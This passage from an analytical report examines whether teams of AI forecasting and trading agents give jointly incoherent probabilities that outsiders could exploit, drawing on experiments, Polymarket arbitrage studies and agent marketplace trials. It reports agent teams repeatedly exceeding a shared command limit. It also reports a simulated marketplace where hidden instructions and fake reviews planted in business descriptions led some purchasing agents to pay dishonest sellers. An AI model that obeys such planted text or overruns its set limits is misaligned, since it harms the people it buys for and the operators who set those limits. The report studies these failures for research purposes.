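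The loss was also concentrated in a minority of bets. Correcting the half with the smallest residuals made no measurable difference, while correcting the quarter with the largest gained 0.221 nats per bet. Flagging every residual above about 0.15 would have caught a quarter of the bets, including 91% of those that correction would have helped most. A team that knows the links between its questions could therefore check only the forecasts with large residuals.

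### Comparing the remedies

Kotawala tried several ways to make the team's forecasts on partitions coherent. The starting values differ because the tests used different partitions or models.

| Remedy | Partitions | Mean residual before | Mean residual after | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each specialist searches the web | 30 | 0.260 | 0.283 | One search per question |
| The prompt lists all the outcomes | 100 | 0.235 | 0.090 | None |
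| The prompt also states that the probabilities must sum to one | 100 | 0.235 | 0.081 | None |
| Another model combines the forecasts | 100 | 0.214 | 0.028 | One model call |
| A Claude Haiku 4.5 planner questions the specialists | 100 | 0.235 | 0.009 | 4.7 times as many specialist calls |
| A GPT-5.5 planner questions the specialists | 100 | 0.235 | 0.000 | 7.0 times as many specialist calls |
| A program finds the nearest coherent list | 100 | 0.214 | 0.000 | About a millisecond of computing |

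Web searches gave the specialists more information but did not show them one another's answers. For a question about the world's population in mid-2027, each specialist assessed one range of values. All of them found United Nations estimates of 8.1 to 8.2 billion, and each gave its range a probability of about 0.7. The sum of their probabilities rose from 1.25 to 2.22.

Listing the outcomes helped much more, and telling the models that the probabilities must sum to one added no statistically significant improvement. A specialist that is given the full list can still assign its own outcome a different probability from the one the other specialists' answers leave for it. The full prompt increased the residual on 18 partitions, mostly political and economic questions on which the isolated answers already summed to nearly one.

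In a test on 20 partitions, a Claude Haiku 4.5 planner chose the specialists, assigned them outcomes and wrote background notes for each. This cut the mean residual from 0.231 to 0.113, but every forecast remained incoherent. The planners in the table did better because they could question specialists repeatedly and then submit all the probabilities themselves. The final forecast came from one agent that saw every outcome, much like the single query that removed almost all the incoherence for Andrews and Sarkar. Using a planner this way also gave up most of the savings from using specialists.

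Finding the nearest coherent list works every time, by construction, but the program needs the links between the questions as input. Kotawala acknowledges that this makes the comparison uneven, because the models had to work out the links from ordinary text. If the links are right, the corrected list is always at least as close to the true probabilities as the original. On disjunctions, however, the correction made the forecasts slightly less accurate, which Kotawala attributes to a few questions whose recorded outcomes broke the supposed "or" relation.

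Coherence also does not determine which correction is best. In the startup example, subtracting 0.375 from each probability gives the nearest coherent list, whereas the proportional bettor divides each by 2.50.

| Original forecast | Nearest coherent list | Divided by the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 0.015 | 0.156 |
| 0.73 | 0.355 | 0.292 |
| 0.67 | 0.295 | 0.268 |
| 0.71 | 0.335 | 0.284 |

No outsider could make a Dutch book against either corrected list. But one list gives the first outcome ten times the probability that the other does, and someone who knew more about startups could still profit by betting against the less accurate one.

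### Conflicts that checks on pairs miss

Teams can also produce conflicting facts that no comparison of two pieces of work would reveal. Heng looked for such conflicts in the results of a yearly competition in which programs match terms that mean the same thing across seven vocabularies about academic conferences, comparing two vocabularies at a time. A program's matches for each pair can look sound, but following them from one vocabulary through others and back can show that they equate two different terms in the first vocabulary. In 2025, for example, the matches from five programs implied that "author" and "author of paper" were the same category.

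Of 45 complete sets of matches from 2018 to 2024, 23 contained a conflict that no check on a single pair could detect. In 2025, five of the seven programs had such a conflict. These conflicts suggest errors but don't prove them. The matches involved were, however, more likely to be missing from the experts' answer key. In 2025, 42% of them were missing, compared with 27% of the other matches.

Heng also gave the matching work to AI agents, in 40 tasks built around conflicts of this kind. When one agent saw all the candidate matches, it left no conflicts. When separate agents each saw one pair of vocabularies, the merged results contained a hidden conflict in 9 of the 40 tasks. Checking the whole network found all nine conflicts, but checking each pair found none. To repair them, every agent along a conflicting chain dropped its own match, so the team removed 47 matches when nine would have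 been enough.

Neither study tests separately trained models. Each set of matches in the competition came from a single program, and all the agents in the merging experiment ran on one model, GPT-6 Sol. Two terms either match or do not, so there are no probabilities for an outsider to bet against. Heng, who works for the company Tote AI, also argues in the same paper for the kind of control software that performs well in its tests. The studies do show that conflicts involving three or more pieces of work occur in practice, whereas the example of the three judges showed only that they are possible.

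In another of Heng's experiments, a planner, an executor and a verifier shared a limit of 20 commands. Ordinary teams exceeded it in all five runs, and teams that could see the running total exceeded it in four of five. This parallels the finding that showing specialists a constraint reduces conflicts without eliminating them. Software that refused the twenty-first command prevented every violation, as did fixed quotas for each agent.

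### How far separately trained models agree

By Kotawala's formula, models that agree closely make a more coherent team, at least once each model has been made coherent. Several recent studies find that different models make similar forecasts. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models forecast 104 football matches, and averaging their forecasts improved the Brier score by only 0.0047 over that of the average model. Because the Brier score is a squared-error score, this improvement equals the variance of the models' forecasts, added up over the three possible results of a match. Two of the models therefore typically differed by about six percentage points on each result. Differences this small hardly affect accuracy, but they let an outsider gain about six cents, before trading costs, by buying a ticket that pays $1 from one model and selling it to another.

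*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that the strongest widely available models made closely correlated forecasts on questions from a 2025 tournament. Forecasts from Grok 4 and a version of GPT-OSS-120B with extra training were less correlated with the others. Further training can evidently make a model's forecasts less like those of other models, so a team that includes a customised model may be easier to exploit than one built from standard models.

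In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 resolved forecasting questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Spiro concludes that the three models act like one forecaster with some noise.

A high correlation between errors does not prevent a Dutch book. If one model always assigns a probability of 0.7 and another always assigns 0.4, their errors rise and fall together with the outcomes, so the correlation is exactly one. An outsider can still make 30 cents on each question.

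Spiro's figures allow a similar calculation. All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", Gemini by 14.0 percentage points on average and Claude by 7.1. Both answered the same questions, so Gemini's forecasts must have averaged 6.9 points higher than Claude's. An outsider who bought a $1 "yes" ticket from Claude and sold one to Gemini on each of the 568 questions, at their stated probabilities, would have made about $39 whatever the outcomes. Choosing which model to buy from and which to sell to on each question would have earned at least as much.

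A shared bias creates another problem when each model assesses a different outcome. If every specialist overestimates its own outcome, the errors add up and the team's probabilities sum to more than one. In the startup example, replacing the four models with copies of a single model would not have helped if the copies had given the same four answers as the originals. Agreement prevents an outsider from profiting from two prices on the same event, but it makes a team no more coherent across different events than a single member would be.

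Models may be growing more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that in nearly every pair of models, when both answered a test question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. More accurate models shared more of their errors, which fits the smaller residuals of Kotawala's more capable team. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT and Claude models can both give the same wrong answer with high confidence, but it found only 12 such cases on difficult science questions, and the pattern was not statistically significant.

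Differences between models help a team that pools its forecasts before it bets. Under a squared-error score, the error of the average forecast is lower than the models' average error by exactly the variance of their forecasts. If the models bet separately, an outsider can profit from the same differences. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) trained a program to combine 15 models' forecasts and found that a model's weight depended more on how independent its errors were than on how accurate it was. Nine of the models received negative weights, so a higher probability from one of them lowered the combined forecast. An average of coherent forecasts is always coherent, but a combination with negative weights may not be, even if it is accurate.

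### Discussion among models

By Aumann's theorem, agents with a common prior should reach the same probability if they keep exchanging forecasts and update correctly. Schneider and Schramm (2025) tested a single exchange in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*. Groups of three models forecast 202 questions, read one another's forecasts and reasoning, and forecast again. Some groups consisted of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others consisted of three copies of one model.

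The exchange made the mixed groups slightly more accurate. When all three models had the same background information, their log loss, a measure of error that heavily penalises confident mistakes, fell about 4%, from 0.501 to 0.481. The improvement was similar when each model had different information, but it varied too much to be statistically significant. Groups of identical models did not improve.

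The facts that Schneider and Schramm gave the models did not themselves improve the forecasts, although they had expected discussion to help by pooling those facts. Discussion helped most clearly when the models had the same background information, so the differences that made it useful probably came from how the models were built and trained, which is where one would look for the lack of a common prior.

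The experiment measured accuracy, so it does not show how far the models' forecasts moved towards one another. An outsider can profit from any remaining gap between the forecasts, even if every forecast has improved. To find out whether discussion closes the gap, researchers would need to run several rounds and record each model's probability after each round. A gap that persisted after the models had all seen the same forecasts would suggest that they lack a common prior or that they update incorrectly.

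The groups' way of settling on one forecast has a weakness too. Schneider and Schramm used the median, which can be incoherent even if every member is coherent. Suppose three agents forecast a race with three runners:

| | Runner A | Runner B | Runner C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Agent 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Agent 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Median | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

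An outsider could buy three tickets from the group for a total of 90 cents, one on each runner, with each ticket paying $1 if its runner wins. The outsider would then collect $1 whoever wins. Averaging the forecasts would prevent this by giving each runner a probability of one third.

Some designers give agents different evidence before a discussion so that their errors are less alike, as in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026). According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), this discourages agents from copying one another and leads to more substantial revisions than giving everyone the same evidence. But it also widens the differences between the agents' prices before they talk, so such a team should keep its members from trading until the discussion is over.

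One of Kotawala's experiments comes closest to testing whether discussion makes a team coherent. Specialists first assessed their outcomes in isolation, then answered again after seeing all the outcomes, the rule that the probabilities must sum to one, and their colleagues' first answers. The mean residual over 20 partitions fell from 0.519 to 0.298, although the starting value was unusually high for reasons Kotawala did not isolate. Sixteen partitions improved and three got worse, but none became fully coherent. Because the specialists saw the rule and their colleagues' answers together, the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

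## Observations of live markets and deployed agents

On Polymarket, the prediction market that supplied Kotawala's partitions, traders with different beliefs set prices on linked questions, and anyone can trade against all of them at once. When a question has several possible answers, each answer has its own price, much like a team in which each specialist handles one question. If one-dollar "yes" tickets on all the answers cost 95 cents in total, an outsider who buys the set makes five cents whichever answer is correct. The sellers together lose five cents, although each may have sold at a price that looked good.

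Polymarket shows how much of this kind of profit traders collect. It is not a test of AI agents, because its traders include both people and software, and the public records list only their account addresses.

### Mispriced sets on Polymarket

Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, searched a year of trading on 17,218 yes-or-no questions, ending in April 2025. About half the questions were grouped into 1,578 markets in which exactly one answer would be true. They averaged each ticket's price over short intervals and looked for sets of tickets that offered a profit of at least five cents on the dollar. They skipped any moment when a ticket cost more than 95 cents, because the outcome was then nearly settled. Of the grouped markets, 662 offered such a profit at least once.

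Links between separate markets were much harder to find. Saguillo and colleagues had a language model list the possible combinations of outcomes for each pair of markets with the same topic and end date. The 2024 US election had 46,360 such pairs, and the model marked 1,576 as dependent. An automatic check cut these to 374, and a manual check left 13. In one of these pairs, one market was on who would win the popular vote and the other was on whether that winner would also win the presidency. Most of the false alarms were pairs with a looser connection, such as the result in a swing state and the national result.

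Saguillo and colleagues estimated how much traders had made from arbitrage by grouping each account's trades into windows of at most about an hour. They counted a group as arbitrage if the tickets together cost less than their guaranteed payout, or sold for more than it.

| Where the prices conflicted | Estimated profit |
|---|---|
| "Yes" and "no" on one question | $10.6 million |
| Several answers within one market | $29.0 million |
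| Two linked markets | $95,000 |

The total came to about $39.6 million. The most successful account made $2.0 million from 4,049 transactions, and the top ten together made $8.2 million, about a fifth of the total. Some accounts traded so often that programs were probably running them.

### How much of the profit was certain

*Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) used a stricter definition and found $291,424 of arbitrage in the same year, about 1% of the earlier estimate for markets with several answers. It required a trader either to assemble a complete set within ten minutes or to use a Polymarket tool that converts some sets into cash, with tickets acquired in the previous ten seconds or so. Saguillo and colleagues had allowed much longer gaps and had let traders leave out unlikely answers. A trader who buys half a set now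 and the rest half an hour later takes a risk in between, so part of the $29.0 million was probably the return on ordinary bets that went well.

Gebele and colleagues also left out conflicts between "yes" and "no" on one question, because Polymarket shows both as views of a single list of orders. They checked this over a week in May 2026 and found that the two views matched across more than 308 million messages from the exchange, except for 20 isolated faults in the data feed.

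Over their whole data set, which includes events listed up to the end of 2025, they estimated a profit of $1.12 million. Only about $238,000 of this came from complete sets. The rest came mainly from partial sets, where the profit depends on what the leftover tickets were worth. Their rules would miss a trader who built complete sets slowly, so the complete-set estimates may be too low, but they are the better guide to profit that was certain when the trader made it.

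### What traders left untaken

Even a certain profit may not be worth collecting. A set of tickets that costs 98 cents and pays a dollar in a year earns about 2%, and the trader can't use the money in the meantime. Polymarket's conversion tool removes this delay for some sets. In a three-way race, "no" tickets on A and B together pay $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins, the same as a dollar plus a "yes" ticket on C. The tool immediately exchanges the two "no" tickets for the dollar and the "yes" ticket, but it doesn't work in reverse.

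Mispricing seems to be less common when the tool can exploit it. In a sample of hours from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 36 episodes that the tool could exploit and 2,098 in the opposite direction. Of the 624 episodes whose duration they examined, 366 lasted more than 50 minutes. The others usually closed within seconds.

Thin order books also limit the profit. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (Cheng, Yang and Zou, 2026) reconstructed the orders for 173 basketball games. It found seven arbitrage opportunities within single markets, with a median duration of 3.6 seconds, and 290 across linked markets, with a median return of about 1%. In roughly three quarters of the linked cases, a trader could buy only about 15 tickets on average, which at that return would earn 15 cents at most. A trader must also place several orders, and if only some go through, the trader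 is left with an ordinary bet.

Competition has reduced the rewards further. The median profit from one use of the conversion tool fell from about a dollar in mid-2024 to eight cents in early 2026, although changes in the markets may explain part of the fall. Ten accounts collected about three quarters of the profit from the tool.

Some mispriced sets result from slow or careless trading rather than a difference in belief. Most of the linked opportunities in basketball appeared in the final minutes of play, when a single basket can change several prices. Traders who are slow to cancel old orders then sell at prices they no longer believe in. Others make mistakes. One account in the 2025 study made $58,983 by buying "yes" and "no" on the same question for less than two cents each. The buyer's profit is as certain in these cases as when beliefs differ, but the sellers could have avoided the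 loss by being quicker or more careful, without changing their beliefs.

### AI agents with trading accounts

AI agents have also traded with real money. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models from five companies $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, another prediction market. For 57 days from January 2026, each model decided every 15 to 45 minutes what to buy or sell, with no human approving its trades. All six lost money, between 16.0% and 30.8% each and about $14,400 in total.

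The models lost money mainly because they forecast the weather poorly. Weather questions made up 71% to 97% of each model's settled positions, and the share of these that made money ranged from 15.8% for the worst model to 53.3% for the best. The models also tended to sell winning positions too early and keep losing ones too long. One account fell 9% in about five hours when several related bets failed together. The same models lost only 1.1% on average in a month on Polymarket, where they chose their own markets. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether better choices or better prices explained the difference.

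This trial is close to the case of the agents at 0.7 and 0.4. Separately trained models made binding trades on the same questions for one organisation, and each had an isolated account, so one model's purchases did not offset another's. Zhang and colleagues do not report whether the models ever took opposite sides. If one model bought "yes" for 62 cents while another bought "no" on the same question for 42 cents, together they would have paid $1.04 for two tickets certain to pay exactly $1. The trial's 2,916 trade records could show how often this happened.

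The four cents in this example are the spread, the gap between the exchange's buying and selling prices, which Zhang and colleagues put at two to five cents in many markets. Two agents that trade on an exchange at the same moment lose only the spread, however far apart their probabilities are, because both trade at the exchange's prices rather than at their own probabilities. If the exchange buys at 54 cents and sells at 56, the agents at 0.7 and 0.4 lose two cents between them, whereas the outsider took 20. The outsider can take more than the spread only from agents that cannot see a better offer. Traders who quote both prices already earn the spread from people who disagree, though the price may change before someone takes the other side.

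Simulated trading has produced similar losses. In *PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026), seven models bet against Polymarket orders recorded during one week in February 2026. Five models lost between 9% and 25% of what they staked. All seven were overconfident. Their average stated confidence was above 80%, but they were right on only 43% to 75% of their bets. The two profitable models earned less as their stakes rose towards $1,000, because large orders used up the cheapest tickets.

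The models also had to label the strategy behind each bet. Six of the seven lost money on bets they called "arbitrage", and one lost 35% of what it staked on them. A complete arbitrage can't lose money, so these models had either misunderstood the term or bought only part of a set, and they would have been bad at exploiting a group of agents from outside.

An agent can lose money even when its forecasts are better than the market's. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, describe an event with three outcomes:

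| Outcome | Market price | Agent's probability | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.80 |

The agent's forecast has a lower squared error than the market's. But if the agent divides a dollar among the outcomes in proportion to its probabilities, as the Kelly rule recommends, it loses 28 cents on average. If it instead buys or sells each ticket in proportion to the gap between its probability and the price, it makes money on average. The agent's and the market's probabilities are both coherent, so the loss comes from how the agent converts its forecast into bets. Gu and colleagues also ran an AI agent with real money on Kalshi for a month to test their kind of betting rule, and they describe the return as encouraging.

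Trading costs add to these losses. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed four periods of Kalshi trading and found that agents that traded indiscriminately could do badly because of fees and losing positions. In all these tests the agents traded at ordinary market prices, and nobody chose offers to exploit conflicts between the agents.

### Agents that shop and bargain

Purchasing agents face different risks, because they mostly buy goods whose value doesn't depend on an uncertain event. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which AI agents represented up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted particular dishes or building services, and amenities such as parking. A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other purchase was worth nothing.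 The customers' agents had to search for businesses, question them and pay.

With ideal search results, the best models came close to the highest possible benefit for customers. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the search returned more results. When the list grew from three businesses to 100, the benefit fell by 4% for GPT-4o and by 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. The agents also accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of market, which gave a quick reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a later one.

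Bansal and colleagues let businesses add false awards, invented customer reviews or hidden instructions to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these, but GPT-4o and two small open-weight models often paid the dishonest business. A Dutch book needs no false statements, whereas these attacks relied on persuasion or fraud that would work equally well on a single agent.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 trial in the company's San Francisco office, in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, each with a budget of $100. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking the employees for approval, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

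Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market that did not lead to real exchanges. In two of them, some employees had a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. On average, Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents did and bought it for $2.45 less. A Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, while in another version an Opus agent sold it to the same buyer for $65. Employees rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, so those with the weaker agent apparently didn't notice their disadvantage.

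These losses came from weaker bargaining. The agents also made mistakes because they knew little about their owners, whom they had learned about in interviews of less than ten minutes. One bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. A trader able to buy the bike in one version and sell it in the other could have made $27, but that would not have shown that the agents' probabilities conflicted, because people can reasonably place different values on a bike, as Alice and Bob did on apples and bananas.

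### What an exploiter would need

No published study documents an outsider who profited from several AI agents only because the agents were jointly incoherent, and nobody has reported a serious attempt outside the laboratory. Some of the traders who lost money to arbitrage on Polymarket may have been AI agents, but the account records can't show whether they were.

*Non-Convex Market Makers* (2026) proves that if separate venues quote inconsistent prices for a family of related securities, some combination of trades gives a sure profit. The proof assumes that the quoted prices stay fixed and that the trader can buy or sell the required amounts. A group of AI agents could in principle be exploited in the same way, but several conditions would have to hold at once, and current systems meet only some of them.

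| What the exploiter needs | AI traders on exchanges | Purchasing agents | Teams that divide up forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to several agents | Only through public orders | Yes, in an open marketplace | Rarely |
| Binding offers | Yes | In some trials | No, unless someone bets on the forecasts |
| Linked questions | Yes | Seldom | Yes |
| Enough money at stake | Thousands of dollars per agent | About $100 per agent in Anthropic's trial | None until someone acts on the forecasts |
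| No netting by a common owner | Yes, if accounts are isolated | Yes, if owners are separate | Depends on the owner |

To exploit the agents, a bettor needs to know their prices. A shopper's agent has reason to hide its budget, and in Microsoft's simulation the businesses did not know what customers could afford. If an agent runs on a publicly available model, an outsider could estimate its prices by questioning another copy, but the agent's private instructions and information might lead it to different prices. Even small changes in wording altered the forecasts that Andrews and Sarkar collected.

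Offers are becoming easier to enforce. Bansal and colleagues describe a payment protocol that Google developed with more than 60 organisations, in which cryptographically signed "mandates" authorise an agent's purchases. But Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that legal and policy frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf did not yet exist. If an owner could cancel an agent's deals, the outsider could lose the profit from them.

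Teams of forecasting models meet the condition that purchasing agents usually fail, because planners routinely divide linked questions among the models. But the teams in Kotawala's experiments produced lists of probabilities and offered no trades. They become exploitable only when someone connects each model's answer directly to a budget. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes a trading agent without that direct connection, in which a language model supplies the forecast and ordinary software selects the trades, sets their size and enforces limits that the model can't override. If the same software handled every model's trades, it could also check whether they conflict.

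If the agents have separate owners, nobody can net their trades. A common owner would bear the whole loss but can usually prevent it by comparing the agents' positions. An organisation is therefore most exposed when it gives several agents their own budgets and never compares their commitments.

Such a case can also arise outside prediction markets. Suppose a retailer's sales agent thinks a shipment has a 10% chance of arriving late, and charges a customer $12 for a guarantee that pays $100 if it does. The retailer's purchasing agent thinks the chance is 30%, and pays $25 for insurance that pays $100 if the same shipment is late. Each agent expects to gain from its own contract. If one outsider is both the customer and the insurer, it gains $13 whether or not the shipment is late. The retailer could avoid this by having both agents record their commitments in a shared log and check the log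 before they sign.
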